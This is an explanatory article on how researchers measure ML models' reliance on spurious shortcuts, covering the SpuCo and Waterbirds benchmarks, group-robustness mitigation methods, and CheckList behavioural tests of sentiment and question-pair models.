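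Errors in sorting the backgrounds would usually make a shortcut look less harmful than it is. If a picture of a waterbird on water is filed under land, a network that relies on the background will still classify the bird correctly, which raises the score for the rare group, waterbirds on land. Joshi and colleagues used confidence thresholds when selecting pictures, which should reduce errors. But thresholds also favour pictures with an obvious background, so the cue may be easier to see than in ordinary photographs. This could matter most for CLIP networks, since CLIP also sorted the pictures.

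The small validation groups add some noise of their own. Researchers use a validation set to choose training settings before the final test, and each rare group in SpuCoAnimals' validation set has only 25 pictures. (The rewritten paper's main text says that this set has balanced groups, but its own table and a later appendix show the same 20-to-1 ratio as in training.)

SpuCoSun avoids the problem of uncertain groups because each object was chosen and the scene label comes from SUN397. Every picture contains a pasted object, so the marks left by cutting and pasting don't reveal the class. However, the pictures are artificial. A watermelon in the middle of a residential scene may have the wrong size or lighting and rest on nothing, and the objects always appear in the same part of the frame. Cues in ordinary photographs, such as a feeder beside a hummingbird, vary much more in position and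 visibility.

The correlations are also very strong. The usual cue appears in 95.2% of each class's images in SpuCoAnimals, 98.5% in SpuCoSun and 99.5% in the SpuCoMNIST experiments. By comparison, all or part of a feeder is visible in only about 30% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) argues that large networks become more inclined to use a cue, and to memorise the exceptions, as the majority group's share grows. The SpuCo results may therefore overstate how much a network would rely on the same cue in a more varied collection. The strength of the correlation in SpuCoMNIST can be adjusted, but Joshi and colleagues kept it at 99.5% throughout, so their experiments don't show how weak it must be before a network trained in the ordinary way stops using the colour.

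## Does a low worst-group score mean that the model relies on the shortcut?

A low worst-group score shows that a model fails on some combination of label and cue, but not why. Suppose a model recognises only 40% of camels on grass. It may treat grass as a sign of a cow, or it may be bad at recognising camels anywhere because the core feature is hard to learn. The training data may have included so few camels on grass that the model memorised them and learned nothing general. The developers may also have chosen poor training settings. Several of these can be true at once. The SpuCo experiments help to separate these causes because Joshi and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures with different methods, starting points and settings.

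### Waterbirds and the methods tested on it

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that combines bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds with backgrounds from Places, another image collection (*Project-Probe-Aggregate*, 2025). *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 3,498 training pictures of landbirds on land, 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. It gives 1,018 for waterbirds on water, but the usual total of 4,795 implies 1,057. The two rare groups make up 5% of the training set.

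Unlike the training set, the test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so "average accuracy" can mean two things. SpuCo weights the groups by their share of the training data and gives ordinary training an average of 97.3%, with 65.7% on the worst group. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* counts every test picture equally and gives an average of 87.6%, with almost the same worst-group accuracy, 65.0%.

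The comparisons below use six mitigation methods:

| Method | Source of group labels | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | Training data | Fills each training batch with equal numbers from every group |
| GroupDRO | Training data | Balances the batches and gives more weight to groups with a high loss |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Validation data | Trains a network in the ordinary way, then refits its final layer on balanced groups |
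| JTT ("just train twice") | Guessed | Trains once, then trains again with many copies of the examples the first network got wrong |
| Spare | Guessed | Sorts each class into clusters by the network's early outputs, then evens out the clusters |
| EIIL | Guessed | Searches for the split of the data to which an ordinary network is most sensitive, then applies GroupDRO |

Even the methods that guess the training groups use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings.

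### What happens without pretraining?

Networks for Waterbirds usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes. In the original version of their paper, Joshi and colleagues also trained networks starting from random weights. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy.

| Method | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.7%, 97.3% | 12.8%, 88.5% |
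| Ordinary, with augmentation | 74.9%, 98.1% | 10.3%, 89.3% |
| Ordinary, with augmentation and early stopping | 80.1%, 97.8% | 23.5%, 82.2% |
| JTT | 83.1%, 90.6% | 15.7%, 85.7% |
| GroupDRO | 85.7%, 94.3% | 50.7%, 65.1% |
| Group balancing | 88.1%, 95.5% | 50.6%, 64.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.6%, 93.4% | 50.8%, 63.8% |
| Spare | 91.6%, 96.2% | 50.6%, 59.5% |

Among the pretrained networks, ordinary training gained 14 points without any mitigation method. Early stopping keeps the version of the network that did best on the validation set during training. Joshi and colleagues chose that version by worst-group accuracy, so the 80.1% depends on group labels, even though training did not use them.

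When networks were trained from scratch, four quite different methods all reached about 50% worst-group accuracy. This is the highest possible for a network that can detect the background but cannot tell the two kinds of bird apart, which would explain why they stopped there. Suppose such a network answers "waterbird" for a share p of the pictures with a land background. It then correctly classifies a share p of the waterbirds on land and 1 − p of the landbirds on land, so its accuracy on one of these groups must be 50% or less.

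Group balancing pairs each background with both labels equally often, which removes the reason to use the background. If the networks had learned to recognise the birds, their worst-group accuracy should have risen well above 50%. It didn't, so the main remaining obstacle was learning the core feature, the birds. The networks had learned a little about the birds, because their average accuracy was between 59.5% and 65.1%. A network that used no information about the birds and scored 50% on its worst group would also average 50%.

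The 12.8% from ordinary training therefore has two causes. Reliance on the background probably accounts for most of the gap between 12.8% and 50%. Above 50%, the network's poor recognition of the birds would hold the score down even if it didn't use the background. Joshi and colleagues attribute this poor recognition to the difficulty of the birds and the small size of the dataset. This experiment can't separate those two explanations, because group balancing draws a quarter of every batch from the same 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, which a network can memorise.

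### How many rare pictures are enough?

Fifty-six pictures of waterbirds on land can be enough for a network that already has useful features. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) describes training on only 5% of Waterbirds, about 240 pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with a random sample and 88.6% with a random sample balanced across groups, while average accuracy barely changed, from 95.3% to 95.6%. A random 5% would contain about three waterbirds on land, and the balanced sample can't have contained more than 56. These networks were almost certainly pretrained, since SpuCo's networks learned so little from the full dataset when trained from scratch.

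Ordinary training on the full dataset also includes all 56 of these pictures, so their number alone doesn't explain its low score. The common pictures outnumber them so heavily that a network can use the background for almost every picture and memorise the exceptions. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, an ordinarily trained network scored 99.9% on its worst group in the training set but 65.0% in the test set.

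A pretrained network may not need any rare pictures. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) presents a method for making the representations of models like CLIP insensitive to the background. The method kept worst-group accuracy above 90% on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird has its usual background.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which pictures are chosen as well as how many. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 52.3% for random subsets of Waterbirds and 63.7% for subsets with a larger share of rare pictures. With group shares fixed at that higher level, choosing easy pictures gave 64.0%, but choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, which removed the whole gain from including more rare pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that even a few pictures that combine an easy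 cue with a hard core feature can make a network rely mainly on the cue.

The cue can also make the core feature harder to learn. According to the theoretical analysis in *Complexity Matters* (2024), once part of a network has learned an easy cue, the training signal for the core feature weakens, so the rest of the network learns that feature more slowly. To measure how hard the core feature is to learn on its own, testers therefore need to train another network without the cue.

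### SpuCoAnimals from scratch and with CLIP

SpuCoAnimals has 500 pictures in each rare group instead of 56 or 184. The table compares the ResNet-18 that Joshi and colleagues trained from scratch with their later CLIP ResNet-50, in which they trained only the final projection layer. Each cell again gives worst-group and average accuracy.

| Method | ResNet-18 from scratch | ResNet-50 from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
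| Ordinary training | 9.5%, 84.6% | 39.0%, 75.8% |
| JTT | 11.8%, 60.6% | 57.4%, 83.6% |
| EIIL | 12.9%, 69.4% | 64.9%, 77.3% |
| Spare | 31.2%, 46.8% | 61.6%, 76.5% |
| GroupDRO | 36.7%, 50.7% | 67.1%, 75.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 42.6%, 69.0% | 66.5%, 80.0% |
| Group balancing | 41.1%, 49.9% | 69.9%, 79.1% |
| Group balancing, with augmentation | 49.1%, 59.9% | not reported |

Group balancing raised worst-group accuracy by about 31 points in both columns, and the change of network raised it by about 29 points for both ordinary training and group balancing. The shortcut and the quality of the starting features thus seem to matter about equally here. The second figure isn't a pure effect of pretraining, however, because the size of the network and the trained layers changed too. (The rewritten paper also gives exactly 69.9% and 79.1% for group balancing on SpuCoSun, so one pair may be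 a copying error. The GroupDRO result suggests that the true figure for SpuCoAnimals is close anyway.)

The best network trained from scratch got 49.1% on its worst group, which shows much less reliance on the background than a score of 9.5%. But a network that could tell birds from dogs and then guessed "landbird" or "waterbird", "small" or "big", would do just as well, with 50% in every group. Only the CLIP networks trained with a mitigation method clearly exceeded 50% on their worst group.

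*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* more recently tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on the dog half alone. With ordinary training, the network reached 65.6% on its worst group. The researchers fine-tuned the network instead of fitting only a final layer, which is another reason not to compare this score with the 39.0% of SpuCo's CLIP network.

### Slow and fast cues

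On SpuCoSun, the fast cue (one kind of object per class) did more damage under ordinary training than the slow cue (three kinds), but two of the three methods that guess the groups had more trouble with the slow one. These are the worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50 from CLIP:

| Method | Group labels | Slow cue | Fast cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | Guessed | 55.8% | 63.5% |
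| Spare | Guessed | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | Guessed | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| GroupDRO | Training data | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| Group balancing | Training data | 69.9% | 64.4% |

These methods assume that a network relies almost entirely on the cue early in training. If so, its early mistakes are mostly on rare examples, and its early outputs separate the examples by cue. The assumption fails when the cue is learned slowly, because the network already uses some of the core feature by the time the method looks for the groups. Joshi and colleagues compared the guessed groups with the true ones and found that the methods put more of the rare pictures in the common group when the cue was slow to learn. Those pictures then get no extra weight. *Complexity Matters* similarly found that JTT and Spare could identify the rare group when the cue was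 much easier than the core feature.

When the cue is slow, EIIL scored slightly higher than GroupDRO and 4 points lower than group balancing, both of which use group labels. The table therefore doesn't support Joshi and colleagues' claim that even EIIL falls far behind the methods with group labels in this case.

SpuCoMNIST gives a more extreme case. When the coloured pixels were scattered over the whole picture, ordinary training without any mitigation scored 86.4% on its worst group. JTT's worst-group score averaged 32.5%, with a spread of 44 points between runs. This low score reflects a poor guess about the groups, since ordinary training did much better on the same data.

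Most of the errors that remain with the slow cue could come from part of the scene being hidden, rather than from reliance on the objects. The best worst-group score with that cue was 69.9%, while a control network trained on scenes with the centre blanked out, which had no cue to use, scored 71.3%. Joshi and colleagues see more room for improvement because they also compare the methods with a network trained and tested on complete scenes, which scored 82.8%. That network is a less suitable reference for pictures with an object pasted over the middle.

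### Wrong labels and noisy digits

Joshi and colleagues also tried the mitigation methods on SpuCoMNIST with wrong labels or with noisy digits, which make the core feature harder to learn. The cue and the size of the groups stayed the same. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Method | No noise | 0.1% wrong labels | 20% noisy digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 74.8% | 56.9% | 67.2% |
| Group balancing | 76.8% | 64.2% | 78.0% |
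| JTT | 76.4% | 64.4% | 69.0% |
| Spare | 78.6% | 69.4% | 75.7% |

Mislabelling one picture in a thousand lowered every score by at least 9 points, because these methods also give extra weight to mislabelled pictures that look rare. GroupDRO's score fell the most. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels keep a rare group's loss high, so GroupDRO gives that group even more weight.

Noise on the digits had a smaller effect. For group balancing, the change was well within the variation between runs. GroupDRO's score fell by nearly 8 points, although the colours matched the labels exactly as often as before. Someone who saw only the two GroupDRO scores might wrongly conclude that the noisier dataset contained a stronger shortcut.

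### More groups and more classes

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy tends to be larger in datasets with more groups. Averaged over the eight mitigation methods in the rewritten SpuCo paper, the gap is 3.4 points on CelebA and 6.9 on Waterbirds, which have four groups each. It is about 13 points on the two datasets with eight groups, SpuCoAnimals and UrbanCars (which has several spurious cues), and 15 on SpuCoSun, which has 16. These averages come from the paper's table of results; its text gives at most 5 points for four groups, nearly 10 for eight and 18 for 16. Joshi and colleagues suggest that settings that suit many rare groups at once are harder to find, and that GroupDRO may put too much weight on one group.

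Part of the increase is statistical, although this effect is too small to explain the whole trend. The lowest of 16 measurements tends to be further below the average than the lowest of four, even if the groups are equally easy. SpuCoSun has about 250 test pictures per group. If a model's true accuracy were 75% in every group, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 5 points below that with 16 groups of this size, and 3 points below with four. The control with blanked-out centres fits this estimate: its worst group was 4.6 points below the average of the 16 groups, although the pictures contained no cue.

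Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vary the number of groups alone. They used CLIP networks only for the two datasets with four classes, so the effects of groups, classes and pretraining are hard to separate. The same problem affects their finding about classes. On the datasets with four classes, methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower average accuracy, while UrbanCars, with two classes and eight groups, showed almost no such relation. They think a harder classification task makes it more important to repeat typical rare pictures rather than outliers, which is consistent with the results for easy and difficult pictures in *Mind the Tail*.

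### Tuning

To compare the methods at their best, Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, chose the three with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and ran each one three times. They trained more than 5,000 models in all. Although all the settings came from recommended ranges, the worst ones reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best ones did. The paper calls this a drop of "over 70%", but that figure is relative. If the best settings score 70%, the worst score 21% or less, a difference of at least 49 points.

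A badly tuned network may really rely on the cue, so its low score can be accurate. But it would be a mistake to blame the dataset or the training method for a weakness that better settings would remove. Earlier researchers had found consistently poor results on UrbanCars for a range of methods. Joshi and colleagues tuned more carefully and improved worst-group accuracy by 23% on average and by up to 37%.

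Such differences can decide whether a new method appears to work. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* proposes training on pictures altered just enough to change a classifier's answer, with the changed answer as the label. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 65.0% to 76.1%, but SpuCo's ordinary training with augmentation and early stopping reached 80.1%. The new method needs no group labels, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to it, but it shows how much the apparent gain depends on the baseline. Results also vary for GroupDRO, an established method, which scored 85.7% on Waterbirds in SpuCo's tests and 90.6% in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026).

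Tuning also requires a validation set large enough to rank the settings, and the 25 pictures in each of SpuCoAnimals' rare validation groups may be too few. Tuning takes the most computation for methods that infer the groups, because each combination of settings requires inferring the groups again and then training a new network. Joshi and colleagues found that the accuracy of the inferred groups predicts the final worst-group accuracy fairly well. Choosing settings by the accuracy of the inferred groups alone would reduce the computation needed for the search by a factor of about 100.

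### Controls that make the score interpretable

The most useful control is a second network with the same architecture and starting weights, trained on the same number of pictures, but with data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. The difference between the two worst-group scores estimates how much the correlation lowers the score, and the second network's errors show how hard the task is without the correlation. The experiment with 5% of Waterbirds comes close to this design. The correlation lowered the worst-group score by 48 points, and about 11 points of error remained in the balanced version.

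If there are too few rare pictures to balance the groups, researchers can remove the cue instead. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% for a network trained and tested on Waterbirds pictures without the backgrounds, so a model could score in the eighties on the ordinary pictures without relying on the background. The paper calls this figure a ceiling, but Spare and last-layer retraining both exceeded 90% in SpuCo's tests. One possible reason is that removing the background doesn't balance the classes. Landbirds make up 77% of the training pictures, so ordinary training may still favour the answer "landbird".

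Class imbalance is also a reason to report the accuracy of every group. A network that answered "landbird" for every picture would score 0% on its worst group without using the background. Its group accuracies would reveal this, because it would fail on waterbirds over both land and water. A network that relies on the background fails mainly on unusual combinations of animal and background, as the ResNet-18 did on SpuCoAnimals. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) reports accuracies for all four Waterbirds groups. In its results, methods designed for group robustness mainly improved accuracy on the two groups with unusual backgrounds, as expected if they reduce reliance on the background.

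Comparisons between methods also need the same pretraining throughout. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, uses a pretrained ResNet-50 for all its image datasets. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. On SpuCoSun with the slow cue, last-layer retraining scored 67.3% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 87.9% with CLIP's vision transformer, a difference of about 21 points. Among the methods that used true group labels with the ResNet-50, the best and worst were only 4 points apart.

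## How does a CheckList test work, and what does a failure show?

CheckList tests cover dozens of behaviours, from understanding "not" to ignoring a typo, while the SpuCo datasets test for a single cue that researchers chose in advance. A model can fail a CheckList test because it relies on a shortcut, but also for other reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed the idea for CheckList from black-box testing in software engineering, where a tester gives a program inputs and checks the outputs without reading the code.

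To help testers decide what to check, CheckList arranges the tests in a matrix. Each row is a capability that most language tasks require. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and other irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logical consistency. Each column is a type of test:

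- A **minimum functionality test** consists of simple labelled examples that target one behaviour, much as a unit test checks one small part of a program. For example, a sentiment model should label "The food is not poor" positive or neutral.
- An **invariance test** edits an input in a way that should leave the output unchanged. If a tweet asks an airline to fly to Cuba, changing Cuba to Canada should not affect its sentiment.
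- A **directional expectation test** edits an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran many of their invariance and directional tests on real, unlabelled tweets to airlines. A cell of the matrix can hold several tests, or none if a test type doesn't suit the capability. The score for each test is its **failure rate**, the share of cases where the model doesn't behave as expected.

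### One template from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sentiment model understands negated praise. Writing hundreds of sentences by hand would be slow, so the tester writes a template with gaps, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each gap:

- negation: "didn't", "can't say I"
- positive verb: "love", "like"
- thing: "food", "flight", "service"

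The software fills the template with every possible combination of entries, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". The expected answer for all of them is "negative". If the model labels nine of the 12 positive or neutral, its failure rate is 9/12, or 75%. Lists of 5, 10 and 20 entries would produce 1,000 sentences.

A tester can use RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks, to help find words for a test sentence. For the gap in "I really ___ the flight", it produces "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists.

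With longer lists, Google's sentiment service failed 76.4% of the cases from this negation template. The software's page, *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), provides test files of 500 sampled cases, and 76.4% of a sample that size would be 382 failures. If the 500 sentences were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But they all follow one pattern, so the figure is precise only for sentences of this kind and is much weaker evidence about negation in general.

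### The results from 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested two research models trained on sentences from film reviews, BERT and RoBERTa, which were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate on held-out reviews. The table shows failure rates in per cent.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
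|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short neutral sentences | Minimum functionality | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | Minimum functionality | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
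| Swap one neutral word for another | Invariance | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Swap one place name for another | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The research models did better than all the commercial services on almost every test that didn't require a neutral answer. This surprised Ribeiro and colleagues because the companies advertised their services for social media, while the research models were trained on film reviews.

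The published results cover only selected tests with high failure rates, so they make the models look worse than the full suite would. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), Luz de Araujo and Roth report scores for a similar BERT on the whole sentiment suite. These scores imply that it passed about 60% of cases, averaged over all the behaviours, still far below its 92% accuracy on film reviews.

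Held-out data can hide a weakness even when they include the relevant sentences. About 18% of the film-review sentences in the validation set contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly. Yet it failed 84.8% of the CheckList cases in which the negation came at the end. This is probably because reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion, while in the test sentences the correct answer depends on the negation.

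BERT and RoBERTa were 91.1% and 91.3% accurate at deciding whether two Quora questions were duplicates, but Ribeiro and colleagues found that they failed on 78.4% and 78.0% of pairs that differed by an important modifier, such as "photographer" and "accredited photographer". When the only difference was "before 10pm" in one question and "after 10pm" in the other, BERT failed on 98.0% of pairs and RoBERTa on 34.4%. A larger BERT model that answered questions about a short text failed every case in which the question contained a negation and the text did not.

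### Did CheckList help people find bugs?

For their first user study, Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its model on public datasets and on its own sets for negation and emojis. In the session, the team proposed roughly 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. Some covered behaviours the researchers had not considered, such as understanding the hashtag "#IHateYou" or a complaint that a room had no air conditioning. The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to use CheckList in future. But there was no comparison group, and the researchers helped to implement the tests, so the session can't show how much of the benefit came from the method.

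The second study had a comparison group. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience of language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test BERT on Quora question pairs. Six worked unaided, six received descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template tools. All wrote only minimum functionality tests. Participants rated the severity of each failure from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use). The table gives averages per person.

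| | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools found almost three times as many bugs as people working unaided. Most of the improvement came with the list of capabilities. With templates, people produced 40 times as many test cases but found only 0.7 more bugs each, less than the variation within the groups. With six people in each group, the study can't rule out a larger benefit from templates. Someone who had not written any tests rated the bugs again and gave nearly the same totals, so the participants don't seem to have exaggerated the bugs they found. The study counted bugs of every kind, without separating out those due to shortcuts.

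### What does a failed invariance test prove?

If a model always gives the same output for the same input, and a tester changes only a place name in a tweet, any change in the output must come from the name. A failed invariance test therefore proves that the model's output depends on the edited words, at least in that tweet. The test avoids the main weakness of the noise tests for images, because the edited tweet is still an ordinary tweet.

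A model can change its answer when a name changes without using names as a shortcut. Google's service failed 20.8% of cases when the place name changed, but it also failed 16.2% when a neutral word such as "the" or "that" changed. For Microsoft's service, BERT and RoBERTa, changing a neutral word caused more failures than changing a place name. Many of the place-name failures may therefore come from a general sensitivity to small edits. To show that a model treats places as good or bad, a tester would need to find that particular names consistently push the answer in one direction.

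A fairness test gave BERT sentences such as "I am a black woman", which should be neutral. BERT always answered "negative" when the sentence contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" for words such as "Asian" and "straight". It had learned only those two answers, so its failure to answer "neutral" is uninformative. But the sentences all used the same template, so the difference between the answers shows that BERT relied on the identity word.

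The failure rate also depends on how the software groups edits. A single case can contain a tweet and several edited versions, and the model passes only if its answer stays the same for all of them. If each edit independently had a 5% chance of changing the answer, the failure rate would be 5% with one edit per case and 23% with five. Ribeiro and colleagues also ignored any change of answer that moved the model's probability by 0.1 or less, which lowers the rate. Invariance scores are therefore comparable only when the number of edits per case and the tolerance are the same.

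### Why do models fail simple labelled examples?

A failed minimum functionality test has more possible explanations, because the test doesn't isolate one feature of the sentence. BERT and RoBERTa failed on 94.6% and 81.8% of neutral sentences, mostly because they were trained only on positive and negative reviews and had no neutral label. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model's probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that their BERT gave its chosen answer an average probability of 97% on the suite, so its answers seldom fell in that range. The models may still have distinguished sentences that express no opinion, such as "The company is Australian", from positive and negative ones.

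Other failures point to a shortcut, especially when two tests differ only in the suspected cue. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the larger BERT texts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was the one who was not a doctor, it wrongly chose her only 3.2% of the time. The bias reversed when the texts said "secretary" instead of "doctor", and it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. A model that just couldn't process "not" should have failed about equally often in all four versions, so the differences show that BERT relied on associations between gender and occupation.

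A model may also fail because its training data contained too few examples of the construction, or because it can't learn the construction at all. To tell these apart, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained models briefly on a few examples from the difficult test set and then tested them again. Some test sets were still difficult after this, but others were not. According to *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), if the model improves, its original training data probably had a gap, and if it doesn't, it may be unable to learn the behaviour. If its accuracy on the original task collapses, it has probably overfitted to the new examples.

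An improvement after retraining is weaker evidence when the new training examples come from the same templates as the test. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested a model that detects offensive text. Five people independently wrote sets of templates from the same guidelines. The researchers then added sentences from the first set to the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on other sentences from that set and on the remaining four sets.

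| Template set | Failure rate before | After retraining with set 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 20.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 34.1% | 13.7% |

The model improved on every set, so it had learned something general. But its failure rate fell by almost 90% on the templates it was trained on and by less than 30% on set 4. A tester with only the first set would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

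### Passing by always giving the same answer

A model that answers "positive" to everything passes every invariance test, because no edit can change its answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth saw this happen when they trained a BERT model further on the sentiment suite's invariance and directional tests, without the labelled examples. The model then labelled 95% of film reviews negative, although only 47% were. On the suite's labelled examples, it answered "negative" only 0.3% of the time.

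Some of Luz de Araujo and Roth's reading comprehension models learned to give the first word of the text or a full stop as the answer. This worked quite well on invariance tests, and the same models had near-perfect pass rates on the labelled tests. On ordinary questions, one model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 85% to 4%. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore combine a model's average pass rate with its score on ordinary held-out data, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

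Some directional tests are almost impossible to fail. One such test checks that adding "I used to think" before an opinion does not make the model more confident, but if the model is already 97% confident, its confidence can hardly rise. Luz de Araujo and Roth also object that such tests treat confidence as a measure of sentiment strength, when low confidence may mean only that a sentence is difficult.

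Labelled tests have a similar weakness if every case has the same expected answer. In the simple negation test on Quora question pairs, the expected answer is always "different", as with questions about becoming "a biased person" and "a person who is not biased". RoBERTa never failed this test, but it failed 88.6% of the pairs in which the negation cancels out, such as "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". Labelling a pair "different" whenever only one question contains "not" would produce nearly the same results, so the perfect score doesn't show that RoBERTa understood negation.

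The templates that Bhatt and colleagues collected carry the same risk, because the annotators wrote only offensive sentences, so a model that called everything offensive would have a failure rate of zero on them. Their retrained model wasn't doing this, since its precision (the share of flagged texts that were offensive) stayed at about 80% on an ordinary test set.

### When the expected answer is wrong

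A tester can also make mistakes, and a template copies one mistake into hundreds of cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth noticed that the released Quora suite wrongly labels pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates. They corrected the labels for their own experiments.

This error may explain an odd result in the 2020 paper. In four of its tests, both questions contain the same two names, and RoBERTa failed nearly every case. Because there are only two possible answers, the failure rates also show which answer RoBERTa must have given.

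| Pair of questions | Order of names | Correct answer | Failure rate | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Nicole related to Heather?", "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | Reversed | Duplicate | 100.0% | Different |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?", "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Reversed | Duplicate | 98.6% | Different |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?", "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | Same | Different | 100.0% | Duplicate |
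| "Is Sean hurting Ethan?", "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | Reversed | Different | 100.0% | Duplicate |

The first three results fit a simple shortcut, which is to call two questions duplicates if the names come in the same order and different otherwise. With that shortcut, RoBERTa should have passed the test about Sean and Ethan, but the released labels for that test are wrong. If Ribeiro and colleagues used the same labels for their paper, RoBERTa actually answered "different" every time, which is correct and fits the shortcut. The shortcut doesn't explain all of RoBERTa's answers, though, because RoBERTa also correctly marked as different every pair of questions about a named person's life before and after becoming an agent.

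Other expected answers are matters of judgement. Bhatt and colleagues' annotation guidelines count "Gandhi was not honest" as offensive, so a model that labels it inoffensive fails the test. People could also disagree about whether becoming more optimistic is the same as becoming less pessimistic, since a person can be neither. The models learned from questions on Quora, whose users may not have treated such pairs as duplicates.

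### How much depends on the wording?

The five template sets for offensive text gave failure rates between 20% and 38% for the same model before retraining, although their writers followed the same guidelines. Some of this spread comes from how many cases each person wrote for each capability, but wording also matters within a single capability. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), a small language model failed to account for negation in 25% of sentences from one template and in 100% of sentences from two others. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that accuracy differed greatly between negation with a prefix and negation with the word "not".

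*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) reworded published templates for measuring social bias without changing their meaning. Depending on the task, the measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%. A single failure rate, or a ranking of models based on one template, could therefore change if the test were worded differently.

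Ribeiro and colleagues partially answer this criticism. Minimum functionality tests use cases that should be easy for any model with the capability, so a model that can handle negation should pass them in any reasonable wording. By this argument, a high failure rate on one template reveals a problem, even if it doesn't measure how common the problem is. Their invariance and directional tests also use edited versions of real tweets, which are more varied than templates. They present CheckList as a complement to ordinary benchmarks and warn that passing the simple fairness tests doesn't show a model is fair.

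The procedure in *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) starts with sentences generated by a language model rather than with templates. People look for patterns among the sentences that a classifier gets wrong, then turn those patterns into templates. This makes testers less likely to miss a problem they hadn't imagined. One such template, "I thought this {noun} was {negative adjective}", produced 3,731 failures in 4,814 cases. Someone must still decide what the right answer is. For example, "I thought this film was dull" usually expresses an opinion, but it can also suggest that the speaker has changed their mind.

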